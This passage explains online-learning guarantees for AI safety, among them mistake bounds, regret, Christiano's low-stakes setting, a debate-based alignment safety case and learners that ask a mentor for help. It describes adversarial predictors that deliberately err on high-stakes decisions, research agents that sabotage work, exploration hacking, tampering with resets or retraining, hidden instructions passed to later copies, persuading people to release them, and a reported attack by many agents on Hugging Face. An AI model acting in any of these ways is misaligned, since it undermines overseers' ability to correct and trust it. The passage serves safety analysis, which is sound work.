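Christiano agreed that the predictor could incur the regret later and said the same was true of any machine-learning system. He hoped to reduce the human contribution to answering very simple questions, which a model could learn to answer reliably on any input, or to remove people from the process altogether. He gave this a better-than-even chance if the rest of his plan worked. If it failed, he wasn't sure that any formal guarantee was possible.

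### Saving up credit for important mistakes

Another weakness of regret is that, unlike a count of mistakes, it can go down. A predictor that beats the best rule for a while builds up a surplus, which it can later lose without violating its bound. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano shows how bad the consequences could be.

He imagines a predictor whose total performance is at least as good as any strategy a person could carry out. He assumes nothing else about it, so it may behave adversarially. It is also much better than people at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. It gains a point each time it predicts the detail well, and loses one by giving a completely wrong answer when someone relies on it for an important decision. With enough trivial details to predict, it can get every important prediction wrong and still match a person's total performance.

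Suppose the predictor makes 999,000 predictions about whether the next message has an odd number of characters, and 1,000 about whether a payment request is fraudulent. A careful person gets every fraud question right but guesses on the rest, making about 499,500 mistakes. The predictor gets every trivial character-count question right but every fraud question wrong, so it makes 1,000 mistakes. Its regret against the person is about −498,500, far better than "human-level" requires.

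The trivial questions could also all come first. The predictor would then have an excellent record when the fraud questions began. An auditor who found that its regret had reached the bound at some earlier date would learn nothing about its present surplus.

Under a fixed mistake bound, correct predictions don't increase the number of mistakes allowed. Once the ten-category filter has made ten mistakes, it can't make an eleventh, however many correct predictions it makes. The bound does treat all mistakes alike, so all ten may fall on important messages, and a learner can make later the mistakes it avoided earlier. For example, a filter could remember every label but sometimes err on purpose. If it happens to guess right on the first message from six categories, it can later deliver six messages that it should block based on the labels it remembers. It makes at most one mistake for each category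 it has seen, so it still satisfies the bound of ten on every realizable sequence.

Halving never contradicts a label it has already received for a category. An assessor who checks that the software implements halving can therefore rule out such contradictions, but one who knows only that M is ten can't. If a supplier quotes a loose bound of 134 mistakes for a learner that could have made only 20, the other 114 could occur at any time.

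Bounds that tolerate wrong labels also permit more mistakes as those labels arrive. In the weighted majority formula, each additional label that contradicts the best rule raises the permitted total by about 2.4 mistakes. A predictor that somehow anticipated those labels could make the extra mistakes on other messages and stay within the bound.

### Comparing a predictor with modified versions of itself

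Christiano's proposed fix is to use a comparison class made up of simple modifications of the predictor, because a person who could consult the predictor would do much better than the predictor alone. That person could take its answers on trivial details and use ordinary judgement for important decisions. The class could contain every strategy that people could carry out while consulting the predictor, or every linear predictor that uses its output as an extra feature.

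In the fraud example, the person who consults the predictor makes no mistakes, so the predictor's regret rises from about −498,500 to 1,000. If a guarantee limited the predictor's regret against such modifications to 100, the predictor could get at most 100 fraud questions wrong.

The repair helps only if that limit is small compared with the number of important decisions. The earlier regret bound for 1,024 rules allowed a regret of about 1,860 over a million messages. A limit of that size against modified versions of the predictor would still let it get all 1,000 fraud questions wrong, no matter when they came. Christiano notes that regret in prediction problems grows only with the logarithm of the size of the comparison class, because each observation shows how every predictor in the class would have done. In reinforcement learning, where a system may see only the result of the action it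 took, regret can grow in proportion to the size of the class.

The choice of modifications also matters. A person can decide to ignore the predictor on fraud questions alone, but a linear predictor can do so only if one of its features already separates those questions from the rest. Christiano gives both classes as examples and doesn't specify how simple a modification must be.

He calls the repair "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". He thinks it shouldn't be necessary, since deliberately wasting good predictions would be very unnatural behaviour, and the comparison with modified versions is only one way to express that intuition. He also describes online guarantees in general as "pretty crude", because they don't describe an algorithm's performance very well even when it was designed to have one. He still prefers them to guarantees that assume new inputs come from the same distribution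 as the training data, which he thinks usually fail to apply once a system is in use.

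## How much damage a bounded number of mistakes can do

Ten mistakes in a million messages might cost the filter's users a few pounds, or they might ruin one of them. The theorem counts mistakes without weighing them, so an assessor has to find out separately what a mistake can cost. If no single mistake can do more than a certain amount of harm, and the harms simply add up, then

$$\text{total harm} \;\le\; M \times \text{worst single harm}.$$

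M alone supports no stronger claim about damage, because an adversary who picks the messages may be able to make every mistake as harmful as the worst one. If a mistake by the ten-category filter costs at most £100, the total over a million messages is at most £1,000, which most operators could set aside in advance. If one delivered message can carry malware that shuts down a hospital, the limit is ten hospitals, and lowering M from ten to one would still allow one shutdown. Only a bound of zero would rule out a shutdown, and a learner can have that bound only if its class contains a single rule, which means the operator already knows how to label every message.

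### Finding the worst single harm

Multiplying the mistake bound M by the worst harm often gives far more than the filter's mistakes could cost. Suppose category 2 consists of payment requests from one company, either all genuine or all fake. Delivering a fake one can cost up to £1 million, while a mistake in any of the other nine categories costs at most £100. With M = 10, the product is £10 million. But the halving algorithm errs at most once in each category, so the total is at most £1,000,900.

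The operator can reduce the total further by choosing which way the filter errs. If the filter breaks ties towards "harmful" for payment requests, its only possible mistake in category 2 is to block a genuine request, which might cost a £200 late fee, so the total is at most £1,100. This works only if someone checks the quarantine, because otherwise the filter gets no feedback on the messages it blocks. An assessor who knows only that M is ten can't work out this total, and should ask which kinds of mistake those ten could be.

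Some harms have no upper limit. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke, 2022) studies what a learner can achieve in that case. Its learner remembers labels, as the filter's table does, and gives a default answer to any new input, so it errs at most once on each distinct input. If only finitely many distinct inputs ever arrive, one of those errors causes the largest loss, and the total loss is at most that loss times the number of distinct inputs. The average loss per prediction therefore falls towards zero.

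Blanchard and colleagues prove that if new inputs keep arriving and the loss is unbounded, no learner can bring its average loss to zero for every possible correct rule. For any learner, there is some rule under which the losses on new inputs are large enough to outweigh all the correct predictions in between. They also prove that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine from the stream whether new ones will stop arriving.

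An operator usually has to cap the damage from each mistake by some means outside the predictor. If a bank refuses any payment above £10,000 without a phone call, a fake payment request can cost at most £10,000, however badly the filter performs. That limit comes from the bank's procedures, so the evidence for it is a record showing that staff always make the call.

### A finite cost with infinitely many mistakes

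The total loss can also be finite when the number of mistakes is not. In *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study learners that predict a number and incur a larger loss the further off they are. If every inexact prediction counted as one mistake, many of these learners would have no finite mistake bound. Their errors can still shrink so fast that the total loss stays finite, even over an endless sequence.

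Suppose the filter has to predict a message's cost from one measured feature, which runs from −1 to 1. The correct costs form an unknown curve with a slope of at most 1, and the filter already knows the cost at both ends. An adversary asks about the midpoint, then the two quarter points, then the four points between those, and so on. At stage j (counting from zero) there are 2^j new points. Each lies close to points the filter already knows, so its prediction can be off by at most 2^(−j). If the loss is the square of the error, the total is at most

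$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} 2^{j}\times\left(2^{-j}\right)^2 \;=\; \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} 2^{-j} \;=\; 2.$$

If the loss is the error itself, the same calculation allows one unit of loss at every stage, so the total grows without limit. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove more generally that, for curves of limited steepness over d features and a loss equal to the error raised to the power q, the best total loss is finite exactly when q is greater than d.

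The same contrast appears in small neural networks. Even a network with one input and two ReLU units (a standard building block of such networks) has no finite mistake bound. Its total squared error is finite, and for k units and d inputs it grows in proportion to k², apart from a factor that depends on log d. These results use a dimension from *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (2023), which gives each node of the mistake tree a size equal to the gap between its two possible labels. This dimension equals the best achievable total loss to within a factor of two.

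A supplier whose predictor outputs quantities may therefore have a good guarantee on total loss but no mistake bound. The assessor should check that the loss in the theorem matches the harm in the deployment. Under squared error, a hundred errors of 0.1 count the same as one error of 1. If harm is proportional to the error, the hundred small errors do ten times as much harm as the large one.

### The low-stakes setting

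In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed that alignment researchers first work on low-stakes deployments, where no small number of decisions can do much harm. In these deployments, only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of preventing rare disasters, and did not claim that most uses of advanced AI are low-stakes.

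His formal version compares the system with an aligned one, meaning one that acts as its operators would want. The aim is to lose no more than

$$O\!\left(\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}\right)$$

relative to the aligned system. Here ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, k is the latency, T is the number of decisions, and the O again leaves out a constant factor.

The argument for this target replaces a comparison of two whole histories with a sum over single decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of everything that follows if the system outputs y at step t and behaves like the aligned system from then on. Let y_t be the actual output and y*_t the aligned one.

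- U_t(y_t) describes a system that did what it really did up to step t and was aligned afterwards.
- U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) describes the same history, because the output at step t + 1 is already the aligned one. The two values are therefore equal.
- Adding up the losses at each step then cancels everything except the beginning and the end:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\Big] \;=\; U_1(y^*_1)-U_T(y_T).$$

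The right-hand side is the value the system would achieve if it were aligned throughout, minus the value it does achieve. The left-hand side is a regret in which no term exceeds ρ. If the operator could measure U exactly and the learner had an ordinary regret bound, the loss would grow no faster than √T.

With £100 as the most one message can cost, and leaving out the constant, the formula gives these amounts:

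| Messages | Most that could be lost | Formula with k = 1 | Formula with k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | £100 million | £100,000 (0.1%) | £50 million (50%) |
| 100 million | £10 billion | £1 million (0.01%) | £500 million (5%) |

When its assumptions hold, the halving algorithm loses at most £1,000 with immediate labels and £500,000 with a latency of 500, however many messages it handles. The low-stakes loss keeps growing with the number of messages, though the loss per message shrinks. Latency matters a great deal because ρk, here £50,000, is the damage the system can do before it learns anything. Christiano regards the target as meaningful only if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

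No theorem guarantees this for a neural network. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the network's parameters a little after each batch of examples. It has a √T regret bound when the loss is convex (roughly, when its graph is a single bowl, so that any low point is the lowest), but a neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano gives three reasons for expecting similar behaviour anyway. First, when training fails to find the best network, it holds back aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best network that training can find. Second, any satisfactory alignment method must explain why an aligned network is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation would supply most of what the regret argument needs. Third, the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this behaviour, though he said he would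 change his mind if others were not.

These are reasonable grounds for a research plan, but they don't give an assessor a number. Without a theorem, nobody knows the constant that the big-O notation omits. A comparison with the best network that training can find also doesn't show how good that network is, which is the usual weakness of a regret bound.

Christiano also warned that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong. Safeguards might force every large change to happen in thousands of small steps, and people who can't understand the steps could approve each one while the situation deteriorates. Retraining would not prevent this, because it corrects only the errors that somebody recognises.

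### A safety case built on an error rate

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will be safe where its developers intend to use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use Christiano's low-stakes setting to outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data or hiding bugs in code.

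The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and let it run for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in which it does the equivalent of one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the system answers the developers' questions directly but cannot run code, and it needs a separate safety argument.

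The developers train the agent by debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a model that imitates human judges decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honest answers are the best strategy, because an opponent as capable as the speaker can expose a false one. The safety case then has four main claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
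2. When both play that well, the system errs in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate never rises above a slightly larger fraction ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 1 can fail if a debater deliberately avoids a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule this out and call it a major gap. A commenter on the forum version, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, thought the gap was even larger. The commenter argued that a complete solution would have to make an AI reveal anything it knows that people can verify, and that this is already most of the alignment problem.

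Claim 2 depends on what kind of errors the judges make. Random errors should cancel out over a long training run, but systematic ones would teach the agent to repeat them, as with the filter whose reviewers all pass the same fraudulent invoices.

The evidence for claim 3 is that training never stops. Debates evaluate every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain it every k steps under the same rewards. If the questions change, the agent may do worse for a while, but the debates produce new training data from the new questions. Because the agent is not a frozen predictor, the argument doesn't need to assume that deployment resembles training.

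As an additional check on the finished paper, developers train a version of the model to look for false claims, run n debates on the paper, and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, one in 1,000 would pass three. Three debates are no better than one, however, if the same blind spot lets the paper through every time.

None of this makes the number of errors finite. Buhl and colleagues give a version of their bound in terms of lost value:

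$$O\!\left(\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon'\,T\right).$$

The part with √T is the cost of learning, as in Christiano's formula. The part with ε′T is the cost of a training objective that is itself wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, and more training cannot remove it. With immediate retraining, ε′ = 0.1% and constants left out, the two parts compare with a mistake bound of ten as follows:

| Actions | Cost of learning | Cost of the wrong objective | Mistake bound of ten |
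|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100ρ | 10ρ | 10ρ |
| 1 million | 1,000ρ | 1,000ρ | 10ρ |
| 100 million | 10,000ρ | 100,000ρ | 10ρ |

In the long run, the objective's error rate dominates the loss per action, which never falls below about ρε′. A mistake bound has no such term because it assumes that some correct rule agrees with every label. The debate argument assumes less, so its guarantee is weaker.

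### Counting the bad actions

Claim 4 has to connect an error rate with an outcome. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as a capable adversary could make it do, because nobody can predict where the judges will fail. They define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that can cause an unacceptable outcome. The safety case must show that the agent can't take Z bad actions in one run.

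Z describes some dangers better than ρ, the worst harm per mistake. Suppose 25 falsified results would together persuade a company to release a dangerous system, but 24 would not. The twenty-fifth falsification accounts for all the harm of the disaster, so ρ is enormous and the product Mρ is useless. But Z is 25, so a mistake bound of ten would rule out the disaster. Whenever M is below Z, the mistakes can't add up to the unacceptable outcome, no matter when they occur. If one mistake is ruinous, Z is one, and only a bound of zero rules out the outcome.

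An error rate gives only a probability that a run will contain Z or more bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and Z is 25. A run then contains ten bad actions on average. If each action is bad independently of the others, the number of bad actions in a run follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 25 or more is about 5 in 100,000.

That looks reassuring, but small changes in the inputs alter it greatly:

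| Error rate | Z | Expected bad actions per run | Chance of reaching Z in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 15 | 10 | 8% |
| 0.2% | 25 | 20 | 16% |

Doubling the error rate makes the disaster about 3,000 times more likely, so developers need to know ε and Z quite precisely. Z is harder to establish. Buhl and colleagues propose estimating it by threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attack could succeed. If the experts miss a clever attack that needs only 15 actions, their estimate of Z will be too high.

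The chance of reaching Z at least once also grows with the number of runs. At 5 in 100,000 per run, it is about 0.5% over 100 runs and nearly 5% over 1,000.

The calculation also depends on whether the 0.1% is a strict limit on each run or an average over many runs. A strict limit would allow at most ten bad actions per run, which would make Z impossible without any appeal to probability. But an error rate is normally an average over a deployment. An average doesn't require bad actions to be spread evenly across runs, just as a mistake bound doesn't limit when mistakes occur. Over 100 runs, an average of 0.1% permits 1,000 bad actions, so 40 runs could have 25 each while the other 60 have none.

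Retraining during the run helps only if it comes soon enough. If the agent handles a new kind of question badly, it can keep doing so for k actions before an update corrects it. With k = 500 and Z = 25, it could take 500 bad actions, twenty times Z, before the first correction. Retraining can stop the bad actions before they reach Z only if the latency k is below Z and the debates identify the actions as bad.

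### Errors that come together

The figure of 5 in 100,000 assumes that errors are independent, which is hard to defend for one system that acts 10,000 times. Suppose the agent errs on 5% of its actions in one run out of every 100, because the question in that run is on a subject where the judges are easily misled. In the other 99 runs it errs on about 0.05%. The overall average is still 0.1%, but the bad run contains about 500 bad actions, so it almost certainly passes 25. The chance of reaching Z in a random run is now about 1%, roughly 200 times the earlier figure.

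An assessor can't distinguish these two cases by testing the average and would have to look at how errors vary between runs. Even then, a sample of 50 runs would include no bad runs about 60% of the time.

Running many copies of one system makes the problem worse, because the copies may fail for the same reason. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This is evidence that the errors of copies are correlated.

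Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the debate safety case's four authors, describe the same difficulty in combining many pieces of research into a verdict on whether a new system is safe. Their example is ten papers that share an unproved assumption. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten billion cases. But if the shared assumption has a 5% chance of being false, all ten are wrong at least 5% of the time.

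They blame the agents' common training, biases that human reviewers share, and methods that research projects share. Some of these links are obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique for inspecting a network. A careful search can miss others, because a group of results can be linked even when no two of them are.

For example, suppose checks A and B each miss half of all errors, independently of each other, and check C misses an error exactly when A and B both catch it or both miss it. Any two of the checks look independent, so a developer who tests them only in pairs will not discover that all three miss the same error a quarter of the time, twice as often as independent checks would.

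The correlations can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new system that learns to manipulate its own training. Every paper that assumed this was impossible would then fail at once, even if the papers had seemed unrelated. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the correlations, but if an agent chooses the papers, the verdict depends on the agent's judgement instead. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other kinds of safety case, such as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record how the uncertainty in one piece of evidence affects another.

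### What could defeat the low-stakes claim

Buhl and colleagues list several "defeaters", facts that would undermine their argument if true. Continued training may make the agent capable of finding an attack that takes fewer actions. Z would then fall while the developers still relied on the old estimate. The agent might also mislead people slowly, with statements that are not technically false and that no debate penalises. Regular resets make this harder to coordinate, but they can't undo the effect of papers the developers have already read.

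Developers might also stop following the procedure, for instance by skipping the debates when they are in a hurry. The paper suggests regular checks by outsiders, and an assessor can ask for the results of those checks.

Finally, the calculation could fail if the runs are not separate. It counts bad actions in one run because a reset is supposed to erase whatever the agent had prepared. If the agent interferes with the reset, or hides instructions in its papers for later copies, the bad actions accumulate across runs. Three connected runs contain 30 bad actions on average, and the chance of at least 25 is about 84%. Copies may be able to coordinate without communicating. Because they all run the same program, each might work out what the others would do and choose its part in a joint plan accordingly. The literature calls this acausal coordination.

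A reader of the forum version doubted that the arrangement would survive, because the debaters, the imitation judge or all of them together might persuade a person to let them out of the datacentre. The reader also expected AI to go quickly from being able to help with this research to far exceeding human ability, whereas the safety case assumes a system that is only slightly superhuman.

Marie Davidsen Buhl (Marie_DB on the forum), the paper's first author, replied that the low-stakes claim is "the weakest part" of the sketch. She said the paper should have put more emphasis on the possibility that the deployment arrangements would break down, either through persuasion or because the agent tampered with its own retraining. The team had spent less time on this claim because it hoped to replace it with an argument for high-stakes settings. But she was more optimistic than the reader that developers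 would have a useful period in which they could contain such systems by other means and use debate to catch subtler sabotage.

Her concession affects the whole argument because claims 1 to 3 establish only an error rate. If the datacentre is not secure, Z may be one, in which case an error rate of 0.1% over 10,000 actions makes disaster almost certain in every run.

### When one mistake is too many

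Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Retraining after a catastrophe is too late, so claim 3 fails along with claim 4. They offer two ideas but aren't confident in either.

One option is to apply the checks before the system acts. The agent would propose many candidate actions, and a process like online training would keep the error rate among them below ε. Choosing well among the candidates could then make the error rate of the action taken even lower. Suppose the agent acts only when two candidates agree, and each is bad 0.1% of the time. If their errors are independent, at most one action in a million is bad. Over a run of 10,000 actions, that still leaves up to a 1% chance of at least one bad action, which is too high if a single bad action is a catastrophe. If the candidates share their errors, the rate stays at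 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues think this approach might repair claim 3 but would only partly repair claim 4.

Their other idea is to make further use of the evidence for claims 1 and 2. A method developed to detect exploration hacking, which finds situations where a model would misbehave, could also produce training examples similar enough to deployment that few surprises remain. They add that a proven limit on the error rate should make people more confident that the system is not badly misaligned, even though the theorem doesn't imply this. The judges' errors might also tend to be minor, because people may notice serious harm more readily than trivial faults.

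No data support that last hope yet, and there is reason to expect the opposite from a hostile agent. A filter makes mistakes where it lacks knowledge, but a hostile agent can look for the serious cases its judges get wrong and err only on those. If it deliberately makes one catastrophic error in 10,000 actions, its error rate is 0.01%, a tenth of what the safety case allows. Where a single decision can do that much harm, the system needs a way to avoid guessing, such as asking a person before it acts.

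## Letting the predictor ask instead of guess

The ten-category filter errs only when it has to guess about a category it hasn't seen. If it could pass those messages to a person, it would never need to be wrong. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, made this idea into a formal model, which they named KWIK after the title. Each round has four steps:

1. An adversary picks an input.
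2. The learner gives a label or answers "I don't know".
3. If it gives a label, the label must be right. One wrong label makes the whole run a failure.
4. If it answers "I don't know", it receives the true label. Otherwise it receives nothing.

The theorem limits the number of "I don't know" answers, or requests, on any realizable sequence, however long. Li and colleagues relax the third step when labels are noisy or the learner predicts a quantity. A prediction must then come within a chosen distance ε of the truth, and a run may fail with a small probability δ.

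The model is meant for agents whose choices determine what they see next. In the paper's example, an agent travels repeatedly between two points by one of three routes, without knowing the costs. It tries the middle route, which costs 13. A natural estimate from that trip puts the top route at 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle route forever, although the top route actually costs 12. An agent that tracked which costs it could determine from its data would recognize that it didn't yet know the top route's cost, and would try that route.

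The simplest general learner of this kind, the enumeration algorithm, keeps the same list of surviving rules as halving but doesn't take a vote.

- If every rule on the list gives the input the same label, the algorithm predicts that label. The correct rule is on the list, so the prediction is right.
- If the rules disagree, the algorithm asks, and strikes off every rule that got the input wrong. At least one rule goes each time.
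- The correct rule always stays, so a class of N rules allows at most N − 1 requests.

For the ten-category filter, N − 1 is 1,023, but the filter asks at most ten questions, one for each category. It made up to ten mistakes in a million messages when it guessed, and now it makes none, but a person has to read up to ten messages.

This filter also needs far fewer labels. It needs one only when it asks, so it doesn't matter that nobody complains about blocked messages.

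### The price of never guessing

Avoiding ten mistakes with only ten requests is unusually efficient. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 senders is malicious. As with a single harmful category, a filter that guesses by majority vote makes at most one mistake. A filter that may never err has to ask about each new sender until only one possibility remains, because any of them could be the malicious one. If the malicious sender comes last, the filter asks 1,023 times.

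Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use this kind of class to show how much harder the KWIK model can be. They also show that N − 1 requests can be necessary for cut-offs on a grid. An adversary sends the lowest risk score first and works upwards, and each "harmless" label eliminates one cut-off. Three classes of the same size therefore behave quite differently:

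| Class of 1,024 rules | Most mistakes, if the filter guesses | Most requests, if it may never err |
|---|---|---|
| Any labelling of ten categories | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly one malicious sender among 1,024 | 1 | 1,023 |
| One of 1,024 cut-offs on a grid of risk scores | 10 | 1,023 |

A learner that may never err can need exponentially more requests than a guessing learner makes mistakes. Li and colleagues give the example of rules that apply only when several yes-or-no features are all present. With 40 features, a guessing learner makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that may never err can need on the order of a million (2^20) requests.

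Whether the requests are worth making depends on their cost and the harm they could prevent. At £2 a review, checking 1,023 senders costs £2,046. That is worth paying if one malicious message could cost £1 million, but not if it could cost only £100.

### Allowing one or two mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues looked for a middle course, in which the learner may make k mistakes and otherwise has to ask or be right. Their method for one permitted mistake works like this on any class of 1,024 rules:

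- For each message, count the surviving rules on each side. If the smaller side has at least 32 rules (the square root of 1,024), ask. Either answer eliminates at least 32 rules, so this can happen at most 32 times.
- If the smaller side has fewer than 32 rules, predict the majority's label. If that is wrong, only the smaller side survives, and enumeration can finish the job with fewer than 32 further requests.

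This gives fewer than 64 requests in total. Adjusting the threshold as the list shrinks brings the number down to √(2N), or about 45. The arithmetic matches a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only two eggs to break. For k permitted mistakes, the simpler method needs at most

$$(k+1)\,N^{1/(k+1)}$$

requests, which is 30 for two mistakes. The first permitted mistake therefore saves almost a thousand requests in the worst case, and the second saves about 15. With ten permitted mistakes, halving needs no requests at all.

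These upper bounds hold for every class of 1,024 rules, but a particular class can need fewer requests. Permitting one mistake eliminates all 1,023 requests in the malicious-sender example, while each permitted mistake eliminates exactly one request in the ten-category filter.

Sayedi and colleagues assume that the learner sees the true label after every prediction, including confident ones. This matters if the learner is allowed to make mistakes, because without the label it could repeat a mistake that nobody reported.

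Their general method has to count all the surviving rules, so it is too slow for large classes. They give a faster method for filters that look for suspicious words. The filter asks for the label when it depends on a single word whose status is unknown. If it depends on two or more such words, the filter guesses "harmful", and a wrong guess clears all of them. With a vocabulary of n words, the filter makes M ≤ n/2 mistakes and at most n − 2M requests. Every mistake blocks a harmless message, so the filter never delivers a harmful one.

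Asking can also help where no finite mistake bound exists, as with cut-offs on a continuous risk score. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies inputs that come from an unknown distribution, except for those an adversary corrupts. An abstention counts against the learner, as needless, only if the input is uncorrupted. If the adversary fixes its choices in advance, the learner's mistakes over T inputs grow no faster than T^(3a) and its needless abstentions no faster than about T^(1−a), where the designer chooses a between 0 and 1. For cut-offs and a million messages, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a = 1/6 gives 1,000 mistakes and 100,000 needless abstentions. The paper also proves that no learner can keep both numbers much below √T.

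### When a mistake cannot be undone

A KWIK learner waits until all the surviving rules agree, which may never happen if no two inputs are the same. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, the agent may instead act on an uncertain prediction if a similar case suggests that an error would do little harm. Otherwise, it has to ask a mentor.

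Most online learning algorithms try all the available actions and keep those that work. This fails when one action causes irreparable harm, because the algorithm can't tell whether an untried action will lead to disaster or success. Standard guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that no action has irreversible effects, that actions don't change later inputs, or that the environment resets.

The paper also changes the objective to the chance of getting through the whole deployment without a catastrophe. This is the product of each action's probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Averaging these probabilities would hide the danger, because if each of a million actions carries a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. The agent's regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of its own. The aim is for total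 regret, rather than regret per action, to approach zero as the planned number of actions grows, and for the share of actions on which the agent asks to do the same.

The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. It applies those answers to new inputs by assuming local generalization, which means that copying what the mentor did for an input at distance D adds at most L × D to the risk, for some constant L. For example, if a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too. For a message filter, whether the assumption holds depends on how the software measures distance. Two invoices that differ only in the bank account number may be very close by that measure, even if one would send the payment to a thief.

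*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, shows how a mistake bound becomes a bound on catastrophe. Suppose the mentor follows some rule in a class of Littlestone dimension d.

- A learner with mistake bound d runs in the background and asks about a random k of the T inputs on average. By the same reasoning as for random audits, it disagrees with the mentor at most dT/k times on average.
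- The agent follows this learner only if the mentor has already recommended the same action for an input within distance ε. Otherwise it asks. A disagreement that gets through therefore adds at most Lε to the risk.

Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{total added risk} \;\le\; L\varepsilon \times \frac{dT}{k}.$$

This is again the number of mistakes times the worst single harm, except that the agent now keeps the worst harm small by asking. Plaut and colleagues choose k and ε so that the total shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe an input. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, and L and d are both 1, the formula gives these values for a million inputs:

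| Features | Random requests | Limit on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

Requests about unfamiliar inputs add to these. The theorem holds for 100 features but guarantees almost nothing, because a filter that sends 93% of its messages to a person has hardly learned anything. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that, when n is large, the rates barely improve on asking every time, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Giving the agent labelled examples at the start might help considerably. The agent must also measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector is still a major open problem.

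### What the mentor cannot make up for

A mentor doesn't help much if the class of possible rules is too rich. The original paper proves that, without some limit on the class, any agent that asks the mentor about a vanishing share of inputs is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides a scale from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million inputs spread evenly over them, and 1,000 requests. At least 9,000 sections receive no request, so the agent can only guess there. With L = 1, each wrong action has an average chance of one in 40,000 of causing catastrophe. The agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, which leaves it roughly one chance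 in 80,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

A finite Littlestone dimension rules this construction out. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the adversary can choose only a spread-out distribution for each input, rather than the exact input. Local generalization is also necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and the paper proves that this is impossible in general unless the agent asks for help often, even with a finite VC dimension and spread-out inputs.

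The 2025 follow-up extends the positive result to agents whose actions change what happens next. It measures regret by comparing the agent's whole history with the one the mentor would have produced from the same start. Some earlier definitions compare only the choices available in the situations the agent has reached, so an agent that ruins everything with its first action can have zero regret from then on, because nothing it does afterwards matters. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of requests falls to zero, though with the same dependence on the number of features.

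### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Distance from earlier cases is one signal that a predictor should ask. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses disagreement between models instead. Alignment researchers disputed its imitator's realizability assumption the same year.

The imitator gives each model of the person a weight and updates the weights whenever the person acts. It then takes the few models with the most weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three leading models put the chance that a reviewer would deliver a message at 90%, 80% and 60%, and the chance that the reviewer would block it at 10%, 20% and 40%. The imitator delivers the message with probability 60% and blocks it with probability 10%. It asks the reviewer with the remaining 30% probability.

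Cohen and colleagues prove that the frequency of requests falls towards zero, and that events the person would have been very unlikely to cause stay unlikely. They need no measure of distance, and their only assumption about the environment is that it responds the same way whether the imitator or the person acts. The correct model must start with some weight w and stay among the leading ones. The chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w, where α is the threshold for counting as a leading model.

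A small α makes the imitator safer but raises the limit on requests, which grows with 1/α³. In a simulation, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It had about half a million models and an α of 10^(−14). Each run lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. Across 20 runs, the imitator made about 487 requests per run on average, and no client left.

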